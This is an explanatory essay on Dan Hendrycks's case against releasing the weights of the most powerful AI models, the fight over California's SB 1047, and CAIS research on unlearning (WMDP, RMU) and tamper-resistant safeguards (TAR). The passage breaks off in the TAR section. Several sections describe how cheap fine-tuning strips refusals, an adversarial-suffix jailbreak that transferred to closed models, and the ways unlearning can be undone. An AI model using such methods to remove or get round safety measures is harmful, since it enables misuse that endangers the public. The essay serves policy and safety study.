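# Dan Hendrycks on open-weight AI models and the risk of malicious use

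## The 2023 argument: why releasing weights could help people cause mass harm

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of AI and campaigns for policies to reduce them. He became known partly for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, such as the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU. Schmidt Sciences, which gave him a fellowship in 2023, also credits him in its profile *Community Perspective* with methods that state-of-the-art models use. He has advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023, for one dollar and no equity according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). He therefore argues about the release of AI models while advising a company that could be subject to rules on release.

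In 2023, Hendrycks and two co-authors argued, roughly, that capable AI will let many more people build weapons that can kill millions, and that a few of those people will want to. They concluded that developers should not release their most powerful systems for anyone to copy.

### What it means to release a model's weights

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The biggest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in the summer of 2023, has 70 billion weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its training data and code may still be secret, so it may not be fully open source, but in 2023 most people, including Hendrycks, used "open source" for both.

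A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can only send it requests and get answers back. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, this lets the developer watch for suspicious patterns of use, add safeguards (measures meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help), and keep users from training those safeguards away. The developer can also correct a flaw for every user at once or cut off someone's access.

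A developer that publishes the weights gives all of this up. Nobody receives logs from a model running on a private computer. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, can remove the refusals. Meta can publish a corrected version of Llama, but it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old copy. Some people run open-weight models through cloud companies that could keep records, but someone planning an attack has no reason to use one.

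Even weights released to a limited group can become public. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers on an approved list. Within a week, someone with access had posted it publicly, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #4* reported.

### How many people could do it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. Malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, is the basis for most of the case for caution about weights. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview on 3 November 2023, *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks said that biological weapons were one of his biggest reasons for writing the paper. He thought people who worried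 about AI had treated malicious use as a distraction from rogue AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so if AI assistants gave a hundred times as many people the skill, the risk would grow a hundredfold.

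Suppose N people are able to make such a weapon, and each has the same small, independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when the result is small. If p were one in ten million, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30,000 people would create a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, and three million would create a risk of about 26 percent. Nobody knows the real p. But because the risk grows with the number of people able to attack, Hendrycks and his co-authors care less about the average user than about the rare one, and write that "it only takes one individual" to cause great devastation.

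The argument assumes that p stays about the same as N grows, which may not be true. Hendrycks told the Future of Life Institute that today's trained virologists mostly have no incentive to attack anyone, whereas a chatbot would add "several zeros" to the number of people with the skill. On that view, the newcomers are more dangerous than the experts. But they may also be much less competent. Someone who has read good instructions can still fail in the laboratory, and counting that person in N would overstate the risk.

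*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several kinds of evidence that the skill barrier is falling. The price of gene synthesis, the manufacture of custom DNA, had been halving roughly every 15 months, and benchtop machines could let buyers avoid the screening that commercial suppliers do. In 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing drugs, changed its objective to reward toxicity, and within six hours had 40,000 candidate molecules for chemical weapons. But these were experts using a specialised tool, and the molecules would still have to be made and turned into weapons, so the experiment doesn't show how much a general chatbot would help a novice.

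### Uplift, and the study of pandemic agents

The argument leaves out uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a person beyond what other available tools already provide. If a would-be attacker could get just as far with a search engine and library books, releasing the model does not change the number of people able to cause mass harm.

When the podcast's host raised this objection, Hendrycks replied that ease of access matters even for facts that are already public, and that nobody would want to spread nuclear secrets further just because they had leaked once. He added that recipes for some smaller-scale bioweapons are online, but virologists do not post instructions for a pathogen that could bring down a civilisation. The host asked how a model could have learned such instructions if they were not online. Hendrycks said he meant a future model, not those available in 2023.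 It would have the knowledge of a virology PhD and some capacity to reflect and brainstorm, and would possibly be "on the order of like GPT-5 or 5.5".

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was the best-known attempt that year to bring data to the question. Its authors, who did not include Hendrycks, were mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, which makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

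Each participant worked for one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2 side by side. One was Meta's own version, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other to answer anything, and the researchers then trained it further on virology papers and called it "Spicy". Participants pretended to have malicious intent and had to make it obvious in every prompt. This rule was meant to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, since even a model with weak safeguards will refuse a self-declared bioterrorist.

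Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered version almost always tried to. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. When participants missed a key piece, the authors asked the altered model the right question themselves and found each time that it could supply the answer. The authors could get through the most accessible route in half an hour, provided the user could spot and ignore the model's false statements.

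Critics focused on that proviso, since a person who can tell the true answers from the false ones is already something of an expert. They also pointed out that the study had no comparison group using the internet alone. All participants had both models and web search, so the results show how an unrestricted model differs from one that refuses, but not how either differs from a search engine. The participants also didn't have to do any laboratory work. Gopal and colleagues answer in the paper that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that models make it quicker to find and easier to follow, and that later models will do so better. Those claims are plausible, but the experiment did not measure them.

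The study's cost comparison still holds up. Renting the computers to train the largest Llama 2 would have cost an individual about $3 million to $6 million, while removing its refusals cost about $200. In 2023, safeguards on a released model were therefore almost no obstacle to anyone who wanted to remove them. Hendrycks's group later studied whether better methods could change that. The study's evidence on uplift is outdated because Llama 2 is so old, and tests of virology skill released from 2025 onward address that question far more directly.

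The two papers are also less independent than they look, because the figure of 30,000 in both comes from a 2022 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of the pandemic-agents study. Esvelt's figure was for researchers with the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, a narrower group than people able to "create new pathogens".

### Attackers and defenders

Hendrycks and colleagues say that in biology "the attacker has the advantage" and defenders do not gain as much from the same technology, which makes a larger number of capable attackers more dangerous. A pathogen copies itself and can cross the world before anyone has a vaccine. Their example is the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it.

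They make no such claim about computer attacks. They write that AI could lower the barrier to entry there too, but that it is "unclear" whether it will help offence or defence more, and they recommend using AI for cyberdefence. This passage is in their chapter on military competition, where the attackers they have in mind are mostly states, rather than in the chapter on malicious use. The view that open weights favour hackers over defenders therefore needs a premise that is not in the paper.

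The investor Martin Casado defended open release in a statement to the US Senate, arguing that flaws in closed systems may stay hidden for long periods, while many people find flaws in open systems and fix them quickly. This is the traditional case for open-source software, but it only partly applies to AI. People who run a web server want its security holes fixed, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old copy instead of switching to one with repaired refusals.

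The case is stronger for research, as work from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) itself showed. In the summer of 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and CAIS used open models such as Llama 2 to compute strings of mostly meaningless characters that made a model comply with a forbidden request when a user added them to it. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies took first steps against the attack. One can read this as a danger of open weights, since the attackers needed them to build the tool, or as a flaw in closed products that outsiders found only because they had an open model to study. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* took the first view, calling the attack another risk that Meta's release had enabled.

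The episode also weakens the contrast between open and closed models, because a closed model is not much safer from misuse if a pasted string can switch off its refusals. Hendrycks conceded to the Future of Life Institute that he did not think the developers of closed models had "much of a high ground" on malicious use at the time. He added that this could change, because a company that controls access can combine several defences. It can filter inputs and outputs, and screen the data that customers use for fine-tuning. None of these would stop every attempt, but each would stop some. A company that has published its weights cannot impose any of them on people who run the model themselves.

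### What the paper asks for

Hendrycks and colleagues give direct advice about release in only a few sentences of a long paper. They argue that developers should have to show that a system poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before open-sourcing it. They also say developers should not open-source "the most powerful systems" at all, and should instead offer structured access, meaning controlled use through a cloud service, with checks on who the customer is. They list weights among the things that would be dangerous if they proliferated, and warn that once a dangerous system becomes public through a leak or a hack, nobody can realistically take it back.

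Hendrycks and his coauthors also treat release as a problem of group decisions. Suppose several research teams could each publish a model that speeds up biology research but might also help someone make a weapon. If all but one hold back, the model still comes out, so the least cautious team decides for everybody. Because a release is permanent, they argue, good intentions across most of a field do not protect it, even when none of the teams is malicious.

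The paper does not call for a general ban on open-weight models. It does not say how large or capable a system must be to count as one of "the most powerful", or what test would demonstrate minimal risk. A reader could infer that hardly any large general-purpose model would pass, but the paper does not say so.

They also want companies to be legally liable for what their AI systems do, and they mention strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. They reason that developers have more control over a system than anyone else and so are best placed to reduce its risks. That is convincing for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has very little control after release. The reasoning therefore supports liability for the decision to publish better than it supports liability for each later use. Gopal and colleagues addressed this gap by proposing that whoever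 releases weights, or fails to keep them secure, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever carries it out. They would also require that party to buy insurance against it, much as owners of nuclear plants do.

Hendrycks was less enthusiastic about that sort of remedy. He said in November that liability helps, but no company could pay for the downfall of a civilisation, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing long before the harm does. Insurance has a similar limit, because insurers spread many separate risks across many customers and cannot do so when one event strikes everyone at once. So he could not rely on incentives to prevent the very worst outcomes, and needed restrictions on access.

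### Who would hold the restricted systems

Restricting the strongest AI to a few companies or governments gives them power over everyone else. Casado told the Senate that policies letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI were among the most dangerous risks for Americans.

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the danger of restricting AI in the same chapter that recommends it. They write that governments afraid of terrorism might overcorrect by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could pave the way for a totalitarian regime. Such a regime could use AI to watch a whole population without needing millions of willing officials, and it might outlast the death of any dictator. Corporations could use the same systems to drown out the public in politics. Hendrycks and his co-authors count these uses by governments and corporations as misuse too.

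They address both concerns by separating who may use a capability from who governs it. They argue that the most dangerous systems should either not exist or be controlled by a democratically accountable body under strong checks, and that monitoring should go no further than necessary. In the interview, Hendrycks said more concretely that medical researchers could have access to advanced biological capabilities that other users lack, and that the organisations with the most powerful AI should be separate from the military. Some protections, such as protective equipment and monitoring water for early traces of a pathogen, require no central control of AI.

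This is a reasonable goal, but the authors explain little about how to reach it. No such democratic body existed in 2023, and structured access, which developers could adopt at once, leaves the decisions with the corporations whose power the authors fear. They suggest that nations might eventually build advanced AI together, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, but they do not say who should hold the weights until then. The paper gives people who fear concentrated power more than bioterrorism little reason to change their minds.

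### Hendrycks on Llama 2

That same interview is the clearest record of how Hendrycks applied the argument to an actual release in 2023, and his view there is milder than the paper might suggest. He said of Llama 2, "I think the benefits of that actually outweigh the costs." He thought the release had enabled a lot more research and improved defences against the immediate uses of such systems. He mentioned a report, published that day, that North Korea was using AI to look for software vulnerabilities. He guessed that the tool was Llama 2, though he did not know. He still saw the episode as partly a useful warning, because it made people pay attention to the problem without transforming the economics of cyberattacks. In his view, a system works better under some stress, as long as the stress does not become extreme.

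That summer, his organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had taken a different tone in its newsletter. It wrote that Meta's open approach left the company "unable to guard against malicious use", and accused Meta of having used the same tactic before to avoid responsibility for harm. This is compatible with what Hendrycks said in the interview, because a release can be impossible to police and still do more good than harm while the model is weak. But CAIS published the newsletter, while Hendrycks spoke for himself in the interview, and only the interview contains a verdict on whether Meta should have released the model.

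He limited that verdict to about one more generation of models. He said there was an argument for also releasing a Llama 3 if Meta trained it with ten times the computing power. He was less sure about models beyond that, because people might be able to repurpose them for bioweapons, or they might be substantially better at hacking and scams.

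## The fight over SB 1047 in 2024: what the bill asked of open-weight developers

The 2023 paper did not specify which systems were too powerful to release freely or what a developer had to show before releasing one. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that tried to settle both questions for any company doing business in the state.

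### Hendrycks's part in the bill

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the bill's three sponsors. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of CAIS, which was not a sponsor, although people on both sides often wrote as if it were. Hendrycks drew the distinction when he testified to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July 2024, introducing himself as the director of CAIS and calling the Action Fund its "sister organization", according to the transcript CalMatters published.

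How much of the bill Hendrycks wrote is less clear. In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) credits him with "a big role" in the drafting. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site hostile to the bill, reported that the Action Fund had effectively written it. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said that it gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. These accounts can all be true, since an outside group can supply most of a bill's wording while a senator decides what stays. But none of them identifies a clause that Hendrycks wrote, so it isn't safe to treat any particular provision as his own view.

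He did defend the bill as a whole. He posted a long explanation soon after Wiener introduced it, testified for it in July, and was one of four speakers the Carnegie Endowment (2024) announced for a public debate on 12 September.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* on 28 and 29 August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would rise only with inflation.

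Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the altered copy would be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would remain responsible for the risks it posed.

The bill dealt only with "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered equally severe harm from an AI system that committed serious crimes with little human oversight, and other harms of similar severity. The bill in effect applied the idea of uplift by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

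The bill required a developer to secure a model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. The tests in that protocol had to allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside audits would begin in 2026. The bill did not require a licence or the state's permission to publish a model.

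Only California's Attorney General could sue under the bill. If a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat, the developer faced fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct before any harm occurred.

### One model, two alterations

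Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. One group spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy, and another spends $15 million.

The group that spent $2 million owes nothing under the bill because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a person who fine-tunes a model for less than $10 million is not a developer. Ordinary criminal and negligence law still applies to the group. The company, however, had to consider this kind of alteration before it published the model. If someone used the altered copy to cause a critical harm, the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care. If a court agreed, the fine could reach $20 million for a first violation or $60 million for a later one, plus damages. A company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing under the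 bill, however severe the harm.

The bill's final definition of a derivative covers fine-tuned copies that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a $2 million fine-tune. The drafters almost certainly meant the opposite, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treats cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. Even under the literal reading, the company would not be free of responsibility, because its tests still had to cover fine-tuning by others.

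Responsibility for the $15 million group's model depended on how much computing the money bought. If the group used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, it became the developer of a new covered model and had to meet all the bill's requirements, from the safety protocol to the audits. The company would no longer be responsible for that model, although its own protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its work to build another dangerous one. If the group used fewer operations, it had no duties under the bill and the company stayed responsible.

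The second outcome is quite possible, because a model exactly at both main thresholds costs $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, $15 million buys only 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half of what the bill required. thezvi expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027, in which case the $15 million group would clearly have been a developer.

Cheap modifications matter far more for malicious use than expensive ones. Removing a model's refusals costs so little that almost anyone who did it would spend less than the $10 million threshold, leaving the original developer responsible.

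### How the text changed

The bill's critics were often arguing about different versions of it. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows the April text, under which a developer was exempt from most duties only if it ruled out hazardous capabilities in advance. That version also counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. By 18 June, Wiener and the Assembly privacy committee had removed that exemption and set a threshold for fine-tuning. In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee made the last large changes, many of them similar to ones the AI company Anthropic had proposed.

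| | April–May 2024 | By 18 June 2024 | Mid-August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Point at which a fine-tuner became responsible | No numerical line | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
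| Reach of the shutdown duty | Copies under the control of "a person", without saying whose | The covered model, and derivatives under the developer's control | Only models and derivatives under the developer's control |

The August changes also removed the threat of perjury charges, dropped a proposed regulatory division, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

### Hendrycks's case for the bill

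Hendrycks argued in July that voluntary promises could not reliably ensure safety. He pointed out that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI. He also said that companies had already promised the testing in the bill, in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, so he did not think supporters were "pushing for anything too unreasonable". He wanted the state to act before a disaster, as it had failed to do with social media.

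Hendrycks did not discuss open models at that hearing. When the committee's chair asked about them, Wiener answered that people could already sue an open-source developer whose model caused harm, and that he had changed the shutdown and fine-tuning rules because of complaints from the open-source community.

The bill's campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued more fully that the bill spared open source. It said the bill imposed duties only on developers of models larger than any then in existence, and no new duties on people who built derivatives. A developer could publish even a covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities. The page also promised an advisory council to support open-source AI. An opponent who listened to Hendrycks for several hours in May reported that his talking points included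 similar claims, and accused him of knowing they were false.

The accusation of lying is unfair, but the reassurance was incomplete. Most open-source developers train small models or adapt large ones, and the bill imposed no duties on them. But many of them depend on a few companies, above all Meta, that can afford to train the largest models and give away the weights. If the law made those companies stop releasing weights, the developers who rely on them would lose their best starting material.

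### The objections and the replies

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, had warned in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that the bill could hurt open-source developers and small businesses. In June he argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that lawmakers were confusing the release of a model with its deployment. Model weights do nothing until someone builds them into a product or service, so the law could put its duties on whoever does that.

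Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, answered a similar argument after the veto, arguing that if al-Qaeda fine-tunes a Meta model for terrorism, California cannot expect al-Qaeda to follow its rules on deployment. Howard's distinction works for a bank or hospital that deploys a model carelessly, but not for the malicious users who were the main reason for worrying about weights. The amendments did not adopt his distinction, and the final text still covered release.

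Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a model will resist every harmful change, just as nobody can build an electric motor that is impossible to misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar comparison to car engines at the July hearing. Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee. He said the makers of cars and planes are not responsible for every crash but must follow safety procedures when they design an engine. The bill's change to a "reasonable care" standard in August made his reply much stronger, because courts already use that standard and it lets a developer weigh the burden of a precaution against its benefit.

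Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, opposed the bill in an August letter and was among those who argued that it would favour closed models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of several companies built on open-source software, told the July hearing that the bill would discourage open models in California and that within a year everyone would be using foreign ones, probably Chinese.

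Supporters pointed out that OpenAI and Google, which sold closed models, opposed the bill alongside Meta. Their opposition is good evidence against the theory that big closed companies had designed the bill to crush competitors, but it doesn't show that the bill would have affected open and closed models equally. A closed developer could meet the duty of care partly through controls it kept after release, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The bill would therefore have placed a heavier burden on open-weight developers even though its wording was neutral, and no amendment changed that.

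Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote in *Fortune* magazine that the shutdown duty would act as a "kill switch" and deter people from building on open models, since the original developer might turn them off. The amendments addressed most of this concern. Under the final text, a developer had no duty to shut down copies on other people's machines, and publishing the weights did not give it the power to do so. A small concern remained because operators of very large computing clusters had to be able to shut down customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and such a customer might be running an open model. Few people who build on open models rent nearly that much capacity.

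The concession had a drawback for the bill's supporters. thezvi noted that the shutdown rule exempted open models, but recalling a dangerous one would still be a problem in practice.

### Could a developer release a model whose safeguards come off?

The amendments did not resolve the hardest problem, which Ng had also raised. He knew of no defence against someone fine-tuning an open model to undo its safety training, yet the final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent both the original model and its derivatives from enabling a critical harm.

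A developer could publish a model if tests showed that it could not give serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, even after fine-tuning. Every open-weight model of 2024 probably met this condition. If the tests showed that the model could give such help and that only trained refusals prevented it, the developer would know that a stranger could remove those refusals for a trivial sum. The developer would then find it hard to persuade a court that publishing the weights was reasonable, or that the remaining risk was reasonable. thezvi accepted this, writing that a developer who cannot take reasonable care to prevent such harm has a real problem with its plan and should stop until it has fixed the problem.

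SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models, but it could have blocked the release of the most capable ones once they became dangerous enough. The outcome would have depended on how a judge weighed the benefits of release, what other developers did, and how much uplift the model really gave. A company deciding whether to publish a model worth $200 million would have had little guidance in advance. After the amendments, Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, still objected that liability for downstream use would harm open-source development. The critics were right about this effect, but whether it was bad depends on how seriously one takes the risk of mass harm.

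Better safeguards could have eased the conflict. In August 2024, Hendrycks's research group published a method meant to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards.

### The Gray Swan charge

Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety and security tools and launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from the bill he had helped to draft, because it required outside audits of large models.

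Hendrycks replied on X that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm, which checks whether a company did what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need data from testing tools like Gray Swan's.

The final text supports Hendrycks's description of the audits, which were to examine a developer's compliance and internal controls. The Assembly privacy committee also listed mandatory outside audits among its June amendments, which makes it less likely that he planned the bill around them. But the bill also required testing and safeguards, so a company selling tools for either could gain without auditing anyone. The conflict of interest was therefore real, even if there is no evidence that it influenced the drafting.

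On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, put the stake's value at about $20 million.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving reasons that were not specifically about open weights. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also warned that the bill could hold back useful innovation, and objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

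Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first reason as an excuse, since hardly any opponent had wanted stricter rules for small models. The reason still has some merit, because training cost is only a rough guide to danger, and a cheap model trained for biology could be more dangerous than an expensive chatbot. But this was a reason to add a capability test to the bill, and the veto left both large and small models without the bill's rules.

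California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025) both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, on the same terms for open and closed models. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis. Neither law includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a developer may publish weights even if others can strip the safeguards.

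## Research on safeguards that survive tampering

Hendrycks's case against releasing the weights of the most powerful models depends partly on how easily someone can remove their safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. If safeguards could survive such changes, a company might publish a capable model without giving everyone its dangerous abilities. In 2024, researchers at CAIS and their collaborators first tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, then tried to make the removal hard to undo.

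### Removing dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which researchers can use to test whether knowledge has been removed from a model. Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, of the data company Scale AI, were the two senior authors. Anjali Gopal and Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the 2023 pandemic-agents study, also took part.

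WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public exam on how to build weapons would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about related knowledge, such as the virology someone would need to learn first. They also held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a good proxy for the more sensitive ones.

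WMDP measures a model's knowledge, not how much the model would help someone make a weapon. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to turn facts into a workable plan. TIME reported in March 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 82 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, although research at the time suggested it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did.

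*The WMDP Benchmark* also introduced a method of unlearning, which is training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. The method was first called CUT. It was simplified after other researchers pointed out a cleaner formula, and renamed RMU. The conference version of the paper uses the new name, and its benchmark has 3,668 questions.

RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text and passes to the next layer. The training minimises a sum of two penalties:

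L = L_forget + α · L_retain

- L_forget is the average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the words t of hazardous text. Here M_updated(t) is the activation at one chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c is a large number. Minimising this penalty pushes the activations far off in a meaningless direction, so later layers can't make sense of them.
- L_retain is the average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over ordinary text from Wikipedia, where M_frozen is the original model. It punishes any change in how the model processes harmless material, and α sets how much that matters.

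On Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3 to 30.7 percent and on the cybersecurity questions from 49.7 to 29.0 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. The model's score on the broad exam MMLU fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. Results were similar for two other models.

The damage was much greater in subjects close to the removed material. With the first version of the method, Yi-34B's score fell from 56.6 to 27.7 percent on MMLU's virology questions and from 84 to 46 percent on its computer security questions. Doctors and security staff need knowledge of these subjects. Li and colleagues suggested that developers serve the unlearned model to the public and let approved users use the original, much like the structured access that Hendrycks had recommended in 2023.

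That arrangement requires the developer to keep the weights, and Li and colleagues designed the method for closed models. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, it recovered its performance on the questions. They said the method does not stop people from putting the knowledge back into an open model.

### Hendrycks's second thoughts about RMU

In March 2024, Hendrycks told TIME that he hoped unlearning would become "ubiquitous practice" and argued that the technique was likely to be robust. He had some evidence for this, though it came from a test of only two prompts. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards broke the ordinary Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the magazine that a question-and-answer test might not show whether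 the information was truly gone from the model.

By about the middle of the year he had largely come to share her doubt. Commenting online as Dan H, he wrote that the group had probed the method for a month after release without finding a problem. But over that time he had come to see RMU as "just doing a bit of unlearning". He said it destroyed some important information, which could be recovered, and was "not comprehensively wiping" the knowledge. He now thought of it more as circuit-breaking, which leaves a concept in the model and puts an internal tripwire around it.

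An independent research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, came to a similar conclusion. In its examples, an RMU model answers hazardous questions with repeated words and blank lines, as one would expect if the training had scrambled its activations. A safeguard triggered by hazardous questions may be enough for a closed model, but someone with the weights can try to remove it.

### How TAR works

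In August 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues addressed that problem in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Hendrycks was again one of two senior authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he advised on framing and writing, suggested ideas for the method and provided computing power from CAIS. Mantas Mazeika was the main adviser and took part in most of the decisions, so the paper's aim is more Hendrycks's own than its technical details are.

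The method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates attacks during training so that the model becomes a bad starting point for an attacker.

1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For weapons knowledge, the authors trained the model to turn hazardous text into random noise internally, much as RMU does. This safeguard need not resist tampering.
2. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and attacks it, fine-tuning it for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back. Each step is one small update to the weights.
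3. The developer measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. In the same adjustment, the developer penalises any loss of ordinary ability.

For weapons knowledge, the authors repeated the last three steps 750 times with a variety of simulated attacks. The whole procedure searches for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

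The first term is the average, over the simulated attacks, of a tamper-resistance loss L_TR, which is low when an attack has failed. The developer calculates it on attack(θ), the model's weights *after* the attack, whereas an ordinary safeguard is judged only on the weights before it. The second term combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for moving its activations away from those of the model in step 1. The λs set the balance between the two terms, and in the paper the first λ was four times the second.

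For a model with billions of weights, calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the result of 64 further training steps takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates which way the attacked weights should move to make the attack fail, and moves the original weights that way instead. This is an approximation, and experiments have to test whether it is good enough.

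The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, worked better than the more obvious choice of maximizing the attacker's prediction error on hazardous text. When trained to maximize that error, the model learned to make it spike during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. A model with maximum entropy gives every word the same probability, so its predictions are useless. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually stayed stuck for the whole attack.

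### What TAR achieved

The authors tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, which was small even in 2024. They used up to 28 different attacks in the first version of the paper and up to 26 in the revised one. Most ran for 1,000 steps or fewer and some for 5,000. The revised results for biosecurity show what each part of the method contributed:

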